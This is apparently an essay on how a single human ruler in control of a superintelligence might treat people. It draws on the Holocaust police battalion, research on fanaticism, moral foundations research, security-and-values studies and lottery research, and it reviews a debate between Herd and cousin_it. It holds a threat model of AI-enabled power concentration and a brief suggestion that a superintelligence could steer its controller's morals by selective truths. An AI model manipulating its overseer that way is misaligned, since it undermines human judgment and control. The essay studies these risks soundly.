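The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had no reason to think their victims would be all right. The historian Christopher Browning's account of them, *Ordinary Men* (1992), draws on 1960s interrogations of 210 former members. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from working-class Hamburg, whom the army considered too old to be useful.

Early on 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled his battalion outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them to pick out the Jewish men who were fit for work and shoot the Jewish women, children and old people. He said they might find it easier if they remembered the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then, unusually, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped out. The battalion killed around 1,500 people that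 day.

More men dropped out once the shooting started, by asking for other duties or hiding. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to shoot avoided it. Trapp did not punish the men who refused, and historians have not found a case in which the Nazi authorities severely punished a German for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. So fear of punishment cannot explain why most of the men took part in the shooting.

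Browning attributes much of it to conformity. A man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and risked their contempt in a foreign country where he had nobody else. Those who refused mostly said they were too weak to shoot, so they didn't have to tell the others that the shooting was wrong. Loyalty and the feeling that everyone should do his share therefore helped to keep men shooting.

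One policeman justified killing children as an act of care. He said that he had shot only children, while the man beside him shot the mothers. He told himself that a child could not live without its mother, so killing it was a release.

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same records and concluded in 1996 that the men killed because they believed that Jews deserved to die. The testimony can't fully settle the matter, because the men were speaking to investigators some twenty years later, and under German law, admitting to racial hatred could help convict them of murder. The policeman may also have invented the story about the children afterwards as an excuse. The records do show that it took little to get most of these men to kill, and that killing became routine. By the end of 1943, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced at least 45,000 more onto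 trains to the Treblinka death camp.

### Ideological fanaticism

The policemen did not decide to exterminate the Jews of Poland. For a controller, the more relevant people are the leaders who did, and many of them were pursuing what they saw as a great good. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, describe a mindset that they find in Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism. It has three parts:

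- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence

People with all three traits are the most dangerous. A Nazi with doubts might change his mind, and one who rejected violence would do much less harm. Strong moral conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he worked with people who disagreed with him and opposed violence.

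Althaus and colleagues count 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with about 266 million deaths in all. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst, and that fanatical actors caused 69 percent of the deaths. The two exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. They made these classifications themselves, and say they are not historians and are unsure about many of them. Almost every atrocity also involved a struggle for power, which makes it hard to tell how much the ideology contributed.

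The researchers worry most about punishment. A superintelligence might let a ruler keep enemies alive and in agony for as long as he liked. To find out whether anyone would want this, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted people who agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. These people also had to choose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves it. The share who met all three conditions was 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

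I would not use these percentages to estimate how many people would build a hell. The researchers had to exclude nearly two-thirds of their sample, many of the remaining participants contradicted themselves, and ticking a box about an imaginary hell has no consequences. Most religious believers would also say that only God should make such judgements. But even one plausible candidate who meant it would be too many. The wish comes from a sense of justice that most people have in a milder form. It was only weakly related to sadism (a correlation of 0.25), so screening out sadists would not reliably exclude people who want to create hell.

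### What killed people under dictators?

Herd reads the history of dictatorship more hopefully, because he thinks most of the deaths came from ignorance, incompetence and greed. He estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. In one example, a Soviet party boss promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed. Out of greed, Leopold's agents brutalised the Congolese for rubber and settlers drove out Native Americans for land. On this view, a ruler with a superintelligence would know how to avoid such mismanagement and would not need to take resources by force.

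Althaus and colleagues deliberately exclude accidental famines from their count. They argue that technology will eventually prevent most accidental deaths, so the future will depend on what powerful people want for its own sake. They also argue that intentional killing is the best evidence of those desires.

Suppose a dictator's farm policy starves ten million people while his police shoot another million. Incompetence causes 91 percent of the deaths. A superintelligence that ran the farms would save the ten million. But it would also make it easier to kill the other million, who would still be in danger unless the dictator stopped wanting them dead.

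Herd agrees that such a ruler's treatment of his subjects would depend entirely on his preferences. The disagreement is about what he would prefer once he had no unmet needs or false beliefs. The famine figures are little evidence of this. The intentional killings are better evidence, but weaker than Althaus and colleagues suggest. A ruler who has a rival shot kills intentionally, yet he may only want to stay in power. Many Nazis also believed that Jews were conspiring to destroy Germany, and a truthful adviser could have told them this was false. But Althaus and colleagues note that the torture in the Nazi camps and Stalin's Gulag often seemed to go beyond what control or deterrence required. We would expect this if some of those in charge wanted their victims to suffer.

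One reader accused them of circular reasoning because they selected intentional killings and then found fanatics behind those killings. They replied that people also kill intentionally for land, money or strategy, so the result could have been different. That seems right to me, although the result still depends on how they classified each case.

One reader of the essay by Althaus and colleagues, a doctoral student in sociology from Indonesia, objected that it was too easy on liberal states. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesian anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement and intelligence support. Althaus and colleagues attribute less than 3 percent of deaths from mass violence to democracies, but this count presumably assigns the Indonesian killings to Indonesia's own regime. The reply in the essay's discussion was that fanatical anti-communism drove the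 killings, which violated liberal principles, and that a free press, courts and elections help liberal states correct themselves. Another reader pointed out that Marxists make the same excuse for Stalin.

The reply is a reasonable defence of liberal institutions, which do seem to have limited the damage, but a much weaker argument for trusting a liberal ruler. A controller who sincerely believed in freedom and human rights would face no courts or elections that could overrule or remove him, and American officials who believed in those things still helped people commit mass murder.

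### When care holds people back

Care did restrain some people in these cases. At Józefów, several of the policemen walked into the forest beside the people they were about to kill, began shooting, and found that they could not go on. People found it harder to do harm when they were closer to the victim. In Milgram's experiments, the share who went to 450 volts fell from 65 percent with the learner in the next room to 40 percent with him in the same room, and to 30 percent when the participant had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate. After Józefów, the battalion's commanders left more of the shooting to other units, and the men found their part easier. A controller of superintelligence could give his orders to machines and never see a victim.

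Fairness is even less reliable, because it protects only people who seem innocent. Once someone believes that a group has murdered children or is about to, fairness becomes a reason to punish that group, and care for one's own people becomes a reason to defend them against it. In these conditions, I think the common core gives people reasons for violence at least as readily as it restrains them.

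The average person is a less dangerous controller than the battalion's record might suggest. If Browning is right, most of the policemen killed because the men around them were doing it, and few would have thought of the massacre themselves. With no comrades to let down, many might have sent the villagers home. But a murderous leader who controlled a superintelligence would not need men like them to do the killing.

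## What might a single ruler impose in the name of loyalty, authority and purity?

A ruler could also do lasting harm for moral reasons without killing anyone. He might believe that drinking, sex outside marriage or worshipping the wrong god ruins people's lives, and use a superintelligence to stop anyone from ever doing it again.

### Concerns that protect people and concerns that bind them

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. The theory holds that evolution prepared humans for several distinct moral concerns, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The original version lists five: care and fairness, called "individualising" because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and loyalty, authority and purity, called "binding" because they hold groups together.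 Purity covers chastity, piety and disgust at whatever seems to degrade the body or soul. Loyalty and deference are also among Curry and colleagues' seven values, but purity is not.

In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) reported four studies of people across the political spectrum. They asked participants what they considered when judging right and wrong, whether they agreed with various moral statements, and how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as kicking a dog in the head. They also counted moral words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives relied more evenly on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

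In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) roughly estimate that justice makes up half of the liberal moral world but only a fifth of the conservative one. They add that liberals often fail to recognise the other conservative concerns as moral. People who don't share those concerns might therefore mistake a ruler's strict code for a cynical way of keeping power, even if he sincerely believes in it.

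### The revised questionnaire

The theory's first questionnaire worked best in the West. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the questionnaire did not produce the expected five foundations in a study of 27 countries, but *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for them in 30 societies.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) wrote a new questionnaire using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They tested 116 statements on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other nations. The final version has 36 statements, which people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well").

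The new version splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. The two were only weakly related (an average correlation of 0.21), and in Belgium they were unrelated. If we knew that a future ruler valued fairness, we still wouldn't know which kind he meant.

| Nation | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
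|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Nigeria | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| France | 4.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Ireland | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Japanese respondents gave everything low ratings, so comparing values within each country is safer than comparing them across countries. Egyptians rated purity almost as highly as care, while the Irish rated it 1.5 points lower than care. Purity is also the hardest foundation to compare across countries, because people in different countries responded differently to some of the statements, especially one that compares the body to a temple. Only about 205 people from each country took part, and PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caveat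 that all of them were educated enough to complete an online survey.

In American data, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. But in 16 of the 19 nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Only Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru, equality clustered with purity. The division between individualising and binding concerns may therefore be peculiar to some Western countries. In most places, a controller chosen for caring deeply about suffering could also care deeply about obedience and chastity.

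A kind authoritarian is psychologically quite plausible. In another study of 1,410 people, most of them American, those who scored high on the binding foundations tended to score high on right-wing authoritarianism (correlations of 0.61 to 0.73). They also tended to put more weight on benevolence (0.39 to 0.48), though people who scored high on purity tended to report slightly less sympathy for the unfortunate (−0.20). On the individualising side, people who supported equality more strongly tended to score higher on left-wing authoritarianism (0.58), which Atari and colleagues measured with statements about, for example, remaking society to put the most privileged "at the very bottom".

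### Do private wrongs have victims?

In one of Haidt's early studies, people heard about a family whose dog was killed by a car. The family had heard that dog meat was delicious, so they cooked and ate the dog. American college students mostly found this disgusting but thought it was the family's own business. Many poorer people in Brazil and Philadelphia thought that somebody should stop or punish the family. Haidt explains that he studies harmless but offensive acts because people who condemn them can't be doing so to protect a victim.

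The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks people do see a victim in supposedly harmless wrongs. In *The uncensored truth about morality* (2015), Schein, Goranson and Gray argue that people judge every act against the same template, in which someone who can think and choose hurts someone who can suffer. When they asked people for the first immoral act that came to mind, over 90 percent of the answers fitted this template. People also saw harm in supposedly harmless wrongs, and saw it more often when they had to answer quickly, so they probably didn't invent the harm afterwards to justify their judgment. Ratings of harm and impurity had a correlation of 0.87. Gray's group suspects that purity seemed distinct from harm in earlier studies only because the stories were so bizarre, such as one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken.

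Some Hindu Brahmins in India believe that an eldest son must not eat chicken after his father's death. According to Schein and colleagues, they think the son's diet clears away his father's "death pollution", and that eating chicken would condemn his father's soul to suffer. To an outsider, the rule looks like it is about purity rather than preventing this suffering.

Atari and colleagues reply that theories with a single moral concern came from Western researchers studying Western people, and that nobody has explained why humans should have only one. They also point out that the foundations are related to each other in different ways in different cultures. This reply is only partly convincing, because people everywhere might be concerned with harm but see it in different things. In *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, people's support for censoring sexual, alcoholic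 and violent media depended on how offensive they found it themselves, not on how offensive they thought others would find it. This result fits Gray's view less well, but it doesn't settle the question because offence is not the same as harm.

If Haidt is right, a ruler might ban an act even while admitting that it hurts nobody. If Gray is right, the ruler would ban it because he thought it hurt someone, and care would be one of his motives. That would be worse for anyone relying on the common core, because making him more caring could make him stricter. Evidence that the act was harmless might change his mind if he feared for people's health, but it is hard to see what evidence an adviser could offer if the ruler feared for their souls.

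### Why rules become rigid

People can usually tell a good excuse from a bad one, yet many of their rules allow no excuses at all. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* with the example of two flatmates. If each cleans whenever it seems reasonable, a lazy flatmate can always claim to be too busy. But once they agree that one cleans on Sundays and the other on Thursdays, a missed day is plainly a failure, even if the person really was ill.

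In their mathematical model, people decide whether to contribute to a shared project, and others then decide whether to trust them. With the numbers the researchers use, contributing normally costs 0.5 units, and someone's trust is worth 2 units in the next round. Under a flexible rule, people keep that trust if they seem to have a good excuse. A person with no excuse who fails to contribute gets away with it with probability ε. If δ is how much the person values a unit in the next round compared with a unit now, they will contribute only if

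δ × (1 − ε) × 2 ≥ 0.5

When ε is 0.4, people contribute under the flexible rule only if their δ is at least 0.42. A rigid rule accepts no excuses, which removes ε from the formula and lowers the threshold to 0.25. So people with a δ between 0.25 and 0.42 cheat under the flexible rule but contribute under the rigid one. But the rigid rule also penalises people who are ill or overworked.

The formula leaves out the benefit to other people, so a sacrifice can earn trust even if it helps nobody. A group unsure of its members' loyalty might therefore demand that they fast. A separate paper by three of the four people who developed the model suggests that people condemn drunkenness, gluttony and casual sex because they think indulgence weakens self-control and so makes a person less reliable.

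The model is theoretical, with no new data behind it, but it implies that a ruler with perfect surveillance would need rigid rules less than any previous ruler. A superintelligence that could check every excuse would reduce ε to zero. Both thresholds would then be 0.25, so strictness would deter no additional cheats. The ruler might keep rigid rules anyway, because people who grow up with a rule often regard it as a sacred duty, whatever its original purpose.

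### Tight societies and threatened people

Societies differ greatly in how strictly they enforce their norms. In 2011, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues published a study of 6,823 people in 33 nations. They asked respondents whether people in their country strongly disapproved of inappropriate behavior, and how acceptable it was to do things like eat, laugh or kiss in places such as a bank, a library or a park. Pakistan, Malaysia and India were among the "tightest" nations, with strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them. Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary were among the "loosest".

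Tight nations were more likely to have a history of crowding, scarcity, disease, natural disasters or conflict with neighbours. They also tended to have more autocratic governments and less open media. These are correlations between countries, so they can't show that danger made societies strict. One common explanation is that people in danger need strong norms to coordinate. Lie-Panis and colleagues add that danger makes people focus on the present, so they become less reliable partners and flexible rules become riskier.

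Individuals also react differently to threats. In *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005), the political psychologist Karen Stenner argued that some people have a lasting predisposition to want everyone to think and behave alike. She identified them by asking which qualities, such as obedience or independence, mattered most in children. They became especially intolerant when they thought shared norms were breaking down, for instance after reading that public opinion was deeply divided or that leaders had failed. People without the predisposition did not, and some became more tolerant.

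A controller could have this predisposition without anyone noticing, because he might seem quite tolerant as long as he felt that people broadly agreed with him. Surveillance could then change how he behaved. Suppose a million people in his country secretly drink alcohol once a month, and the police detect one in 10,000 of these offences. He hears of 1,200 offences a year and thinks the problem is small. Then a superintelligence reports all 12 million. Nobody has changed their behaviour, but to him it might look as if society were falling apart.

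### The sincere enforcer

A controller might give everyone a home, plenty of food and excellent medicine, and be upset when anyone suffers. He might also believe that alcohol and sex outside marriage damage the soul. Such beliefs are not unusual. In an online study by Atari and colleagues, participants in India rated the statement "I believe that drinking alcohol pollutes your soul" 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those in the United States rated it 1.8.

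He bans both everywhere. The superintelligence watches every room and steps in before anyone can break the rules, so he doesn't need prisons. Because he is kind, he would probably excuse a diabetic from a fast, and he might comfort the couples he separated. But a gay couple whose marriage he didn't recognise would still have to live apart for the rest of their lives. With nobody in jail and hardly anyone daring to complain, he might see peaceful, sober subjects and conclude that the code was working.

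Rulers have tried to impose such codes before, and three things have limited them.

The United States banned alcohol in 1920 but enforced the ban weakly. Drinking fell sharply at first, but economists estimate that it then recovered to 60 to 70 percent of its level before the ban. The country repealed the ban in 1933.

Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685 and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave, but well over 100,000 escaped to places such as England, the Dutch Republic and Prussia.

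**Rival authorities.** In 1976, police searching Jeffrey Dudgeon's home in Belfast for drugs found papers about his sex life and questioned him for hours, because sex between men was a crime in Northern Ireland. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 1981 that the law violated his right to a private life. The law changed the following year.

The sincere enforcer would face none of these limits. His subjects could not hide alcohol, cross a border or appeal to a court. Perfect enforcement would also prevent much of the evidence that could show he was wrong from emerging. Schein and colleagues note that living together before marriage once seemed deeply sinful but now seems sensible to many people. Opinion could change partly because some couples broke the rule and their neighbours saw that nothing terrible happened.

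The writer C. S. Lewis argued in 1949 that it may be better to live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies". He thought a robber baron's greed may sometimes be satisfied, but people who torment others for the victims' own good have a clear conscience and no reason to stop. This is doubtful as a general ranking of tyrants, since greedy rulers have killed millions. But Lewis was right about the motive, because a controller who wanted to save souls would have a reason to continue for as long as people were tempted.

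### The case for binding values

Binding values also do a great deal of good. Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*, in passages quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of The Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2014), describes research by Robert Putnam and David Campbell on religion in the United States. How closely people were involved with others of their faith predicted the moral benefits of religion, while their particular beliefs hardly mattered. Some of those benefits spilled over to outsiders. A society without loyalty or shared traditions might be lonelier and less trusting. But Americans can leave a congregation they dislike and join another, so this research is evidence for the value of communities people choose and offers little evidence about a code that nobody can escape.

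Reverence can restrain rulers too. In 390, the Roman emperor Theodosius ordered a massacre at Thessalonica. Bishop Ambrose refused him communion until he did public penance, and Theodosius submitted. A controller with the same faith might submit to a bishop even though no bishop could threaten him. But he could also make himself head of the church, as Henry VIII did when the Pope refused to annul his marriage.

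Defenders can also point out that many people who live under strict codes believe in them. Purity scored between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco, and outsiders who call such codes oppressive may be ignoring what most people there want. But someone can admire chastity without wanting the state to enforce it, and some respondents may have hesitated to give an unpopular answer. If Saudi scores follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people there are dissenters who score below the midpoint of the scale. A controller who ruled the whole world would also impose his code on people in other countries, such as Ireland.

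He could avoid much of this harm by letting each society keep its own code and letting anyone move to another. He would give up very little by doing so, and a ruler who valued his own traditions might respect other people's. But if he believed that the code protected people's souls, letting them leave would seem to him like failing to protect them from serious danger.

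## Would a ruler free of want and danger become kinder?

A ruler who refused to let people leave might mellow with time, especially if a superintelligence kept him safe and stopped him from ageing. Herd thinks most people in that position would become better. He accepts that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but he blames the *competition* for power and thinks secure power probably "purifies".

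### How safety might change a ruler

Herd starts from the idea that circumstances shape how people act and, over the years, who they become. Past rulers had bad circumstances. A king who lost his throne could expect death or torture, perhaps with his family, and rivals took advantage of any restraint. He wanted land and labour that he could get only by taking them from others, and his advisers told him what he wanted to hear. A loyal superintelligence would remove all four pressures, leaving its controller with nobody to fear, no rivals, no unmet material wants and a truthful answer to any question.

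Herd's main example of want is Russian serfdom. He says nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money and rarely out of sadism. Some of the worst abuses, he says, seem to have happened when a noble faced ruin and demanded more from his serfs. He admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models.

He also expects that a ruler with nothing to fear would take criticism better. When the ruler heard people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, he would probably ask the superintelligence whether they had a point. People usually deceive themselves without noticing, but this ruler would find that harder, because he would have to order the superintelligence to flatter him and would remember doing so.

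Herd does not think safety would improve a truly horrible person, and his estimates of a 90 to 99 percent chance of good results and a 1 to 10 percent chance of very bad ones allow for such a person taking control. He has many other doubts. Leaders attract flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, so a ruler might well order the AI to flatter them. Herd uses "purify" to mean that a person's values become more consistent, which is very bad if they were bad on balance to begin with. He calls the subject far too uncertain to bet the future on, and would prefer that nobody built such an AI until people understood more.

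### Leopold's two peoples

Herd's opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, thinks subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler had more power over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, and his character can't explain the difference because he was the same man in both places. But greed for rubber might explain it just as well as power does, and a controller of superintelligence would not need forced labour.

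Cousin_it anticipates this reply. He says the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and they fared no better. Herd can answer that the settlers wanted their land. So cousin_it imagines a ruler with land to spare, and asks why he would use it for the people who already exist. The ruler could create new beings that he liked more, or keep some of us and discard the rest. He could do this without fear or want, so removing them would not prevent it.

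Cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser. He points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government in any way. He also expects that if several people controlled powerful AIs, those who spent the least on ordinary people would win. Herd agrees that rivalry is dangerous, but concludes that a single controller would be safer than several.

One reader of the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent, because they often improve only when something hurts. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he wants from an AI and never faces a difficulty he didn't ask for. Few people would expect him to grow into a good man, and it isn't obvious that an adult would do much better.

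The same reader questioned whether unlimited time would help. Suppose that on any given day a ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking the superintelligence to make him a better person. If he could request no other change to his mind, he would almost certainly ask within two centuries. But suppose he also has a 3 in 10,000 chance each day of asking for some other change, one that removes any wish to improve. If he makes that request first, he will never ask to become better, so his chance of improving is 1 in 4, however long he lives.

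Herd replies that ordinary goodwill would be enough even if nobody's values changed. This fits awkwardly with the claim that secure power makes people better. In making this reply, Herd gives up the hope that a bad ruler would become decent.

The superintelligence could also steer its controller's moral development, even while being honest, by choosing which truths to mention. One built by people who prize consistency might keep pointing out contradictions in what he said, while another might tell him that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

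### Safer countries, more tolerant people

The largest body of evidence on security and values comes from ordinary people in countries where life became safe. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart, Pippa Norris and Christian Welzel have studied how values change with existential security, the sense that one can take survival for granted.

In *Cultural Evolution*, Inglehart argues that people whose survival is uncertain unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders, a reaction he calls the Authoritarian Reflex. After the Second World War, economic growth, welfare states and peace between the major powers let much of a generation in rich countries grow up taking survival for granted. That generation placed more value on the freedom to live as one chooses and was more tolerant of gay people, foreigners and other out-groups.

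In Inglehart's best-known measure, people pick the two most important of four national goals. Those who pick keeping order and fighting rising prices count as materialists, and those who pick free speech and giving people more say in government count as postmaterialists. Welzel's index of "emancipative" values combines answers about women's equality, homosexuality, abortion, divorce, independence in children and people's say in public life.

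Countries that score high on self-expression, a broader set of values that includes postmaterialism, are much more likely to be democracies and to pass laws favourable to gay people. Inglehart also links the change in values to falling violence and less willingness to fight for one's country. This is encouraging because a tolerant controller, unlike the sincere enforcer, would let people live in ways he disliked.

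But tolerance is not generosity, and the surveys by Cappelen, Kirkland and their colleagues gave little evidence that living in a richer country makes people more even-handed or widens their moral circles.

### Rich countries that stayed strict

The oil monarchies of the Gulf do not fit the theory well. *Has prosperity fuelled secular liberalism?*, an essay by the social scientist Alice Evans, collects surveys from Kuwait, where income per person exceeds $40,000 and 65 percent of people say they live better than their parents. Yet 47 percent prefer men and women to be physically separate at work, and 56 percent think it impermissible for a woman to travel abroad alone.

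The young do not seem more liberal either. In a telephone survey of 1,050 Kuwaitis, 49 percent of men said violence against women who had committed adultery was justified, and support for honour violence was highest among the young. In Qatar, young men were the group most opposed to letting women work outside the home. Young Kuwaitis grew up rich and are too young to remember Iraq's invasion in 1990, so on Inglehart's theory they should be more tolerant than their elders.

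The political scientist Michael Ross blamed oil for women's unequal status, because oil economies offer women few jobs. Norris (2011), in *Mecca or oil?*, compared at least 75 societies and found that religious tradition influenced attitudes to women and sex more than oil income or women's employment did. She and Inglehart had already said that a country's religious and historical legacy affects how fast its values change. If so, two equally secure rulers could treat people very differently because of the religions they grew up with.

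Gulf citizens may also be rich without feeling safe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), governments there can win support by highlighting threats and sowing distrust between communities, which is cheaper than paying for welfare. This partly defends the theory. It also supports Herd's argument, since these rulers spread fear because they need popular support, which a controller of superintelligence would not need.

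A ruler's security would rise when he took power, so studies that follow countries over time are more relevant than comparisons of rich countries with poor ones. Hedrih (2025), in *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity*, describes an analysis of surveys from 1989 to 2020. It found that increases in a country's security, education and urbanisation did not predict a fall in religiosity, contrary to Inglehart's theory that people become less religious as life gets safer. Religious people can be kind, so this is stronger evidence against the theory than against the idea that security would make a ruler kinder.

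### Security in childhood

Even if Inglehart is right, security shapes people's basic values mainly while they are growing up. In his theory, adults mostly keep those values, so a society changes as younger generations replace older ones. Molteni, who reviewed the research on insecurity and religious decline, also stresses the leading role of upbringing.

Suppose 20 percent of people who grew up in danger accept homosexuality, compared with 60 percent of people who grew up safe. Thirty years after a country becomes safe, roughly half its adults might have grown up safe. Acceptance would then have doubled from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their mind.

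The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that someone who takes control of a superintelligence at 55 would become kinder. If he grew up poor and frightened, he formed his values long ago, and if he grew up safe, as many executives of American AI companies presumably did, he has already had most of the benefit of security. Security might affect his children more, but they could miss the experience of trade and democracy, from which people seem to learn to treat strangers fairly.

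Adults do sometimes change quickly. In Inglehart's account, tolerance of gay people spread slowly at first, as the young replaced the old. Once tolerance looked like the dominant view in rich countries, the pressure to conform, which had slowed the change, began to speed it up, and even elderly judges changed their minds. A controller would have much less reason to care what the majority thought.

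Inglehart also thinks that falling security can revive the Authoritarian Reflex, so greater security might calm it. In *Superheroes for change*, Napier, Huang and colleagues asked people to imagine having a superpower. Conservatives who imagined being invulnerable gave more socially progressive answers than those who imagined flying, though their economic views did not shift in the same way. Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism* quotes the researchers' caveat that such changes last only as long as the feeling of safety. A controller might feel safe for life, or he might get used to safety and start worrying about smaller things.

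### Adults who suddenly become rich

Lotteries are a better test of how security changes adults, because chance decides who gets the money. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after draws in which they had won a total of $277 million. Larger prizes had no detectable effect on players' views about redistribution and immigration, or on their moral values, measured by how they judged seven kinds of behaviour.

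Larger prizes did make people more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, by 0.044 standard deviations per $100,000. Under Sweden's old wealth tax, someone who won $100,000 would have owed up to $803 a year, so self-interest is a likely explanation.

In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) studied lottery winners in Sweden and the United States. American men in the poorest tenth are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence over five years as men in the richest tenth, but winning $100,000 did not measurably reduce Swedish players' risk of a conviction in the next seven years. The average risk was 3.77 percent, and the results rule out a reduction of more than 0.11 percentage points. American winners were no less likely to go to prison, and the researchers found no significant effect on winners' children in either country.

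Poverty and crime are correlated, but giving people money did not reduce crime. Herd's example of the serfs could mislead in the same way, because nobles who were short of money may have been cruel for other reasons too.

Lindqvist and Östling, in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, found that large prizes raised Swedish winners' satisfaction with life for more than a decade, but had significantly smaller effects on happiness. Herd believes that happy or fulfilled people almost never abuse those in their power, and expects a ruler with a superintelligence to be both. But as far as the survey could measure, the winners became neither morally better nor worse. However, they were already fairly secure because Sweden has a generous welfare state, and no prize put them beyond the reach of the law.

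Billionaires are closer to a controller of superintelligence in how much they could afford to give away. More than 200 of the world's richest people have signed the Giving Pledge, promising to give at least half their wealth to good causes during their lives or in their wills. But Forbes estimates that most of the 400 richest Americans have so far given away less than 5 percent of their wealth. Some may plan to give later or want to keep control of their companies.

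Cousin_it thinks people are not very good by nature, since rich societies could easily prevent homelessness and do not. Herd replies that even a stingy ruler would be good enough for most purposes. If a superintelligence made the world economy a thousand times larger and its controller gave away 1 percent, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces today.

### Rulers with little to fear

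No ruler has ever been completely safe, as Herd says, but a few had little to fear for decades. The Roman emperor Augustus fits Herd's theory quite well. While he was fighting for power, he and his allies published lists of enemies whom anyone was allowed to kill. After beating his rivals, he ruled for more than forty years and became known for pardoning people. The philosopher Seneca held him up as an example to Nero but would not call "weary cruelty" mercy. Augustus also banished his daughter for adultery, which he had made a crime.

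Louis XIV is a harder case for Herd. He had governed in person for 24 years and had no serious rival at home when he outlawed Protestant worship. French Protestants had lost their fortresses more than half a century earlier, so they were hardly a military threat. But officials had encouraged him to believe that most of them had already converted. An honest adviser could have told him how many had converted only because soldiers were living in their homes.

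### Status, admiration and revenge

Only one person could be the most admired, however much a superintelligence produced. A reader of the debate pointed out that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape the culture to keep people's good opinion. Herd called this a good point, but he thinks this worry is far milder than the fear of torture and that the easiest way to be liked is to give people what they want. The ruler could instead have the superintelligence make everyone admire him, but Herd doubts that forced admiration would satisfy anybody for long.

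Public honors seem to have satisfied Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until 2006. He renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. Herd jokes that people under a ruler called Sam might have to celebrate "Samday" every week, which would be a minor burden if they had good lives. Turkmens had to live with Niyazov's calendar but did not have good lives. In 2005, he reportedly ordered hospitals outside the capital to close.

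Status may matter less to most people. Brännlund and colleagues cite survey evidence that it played little part in how Swedish lottery winners spent their prizes. But those winners had only bought a ticket, while a controller may have spent years beating rivals, and someone who does that probably cares more about rank. Inglehart observes that authoritarian movements have recently grown in countries with abundant resources, which he attributes to inequality. People can evidently feel threatened amid plenty, and a ruler might feel threatened by anyone nearly as popular as he is.

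Safety would remove one reason for revenge, the need to deter the next attack, but some people simply want those who wronged them to suffer. One reader suspected that a ruler who thought himself good would call his punishments "incentives" and say that people whose lives became hell had chosen it. Herd answered that rewards could encourage better behaviour without punishment.

He also doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries. He may be right, but a ruler can act on a grudge in his first week. Charles II was easygoing and pardoned most of his father's enemies after regaining the English throne in 1660. His government still executed about a dozen of the people it held responsible for his father's death, and Parliament had Oliver Cromwell's corpse dug up and hanged.

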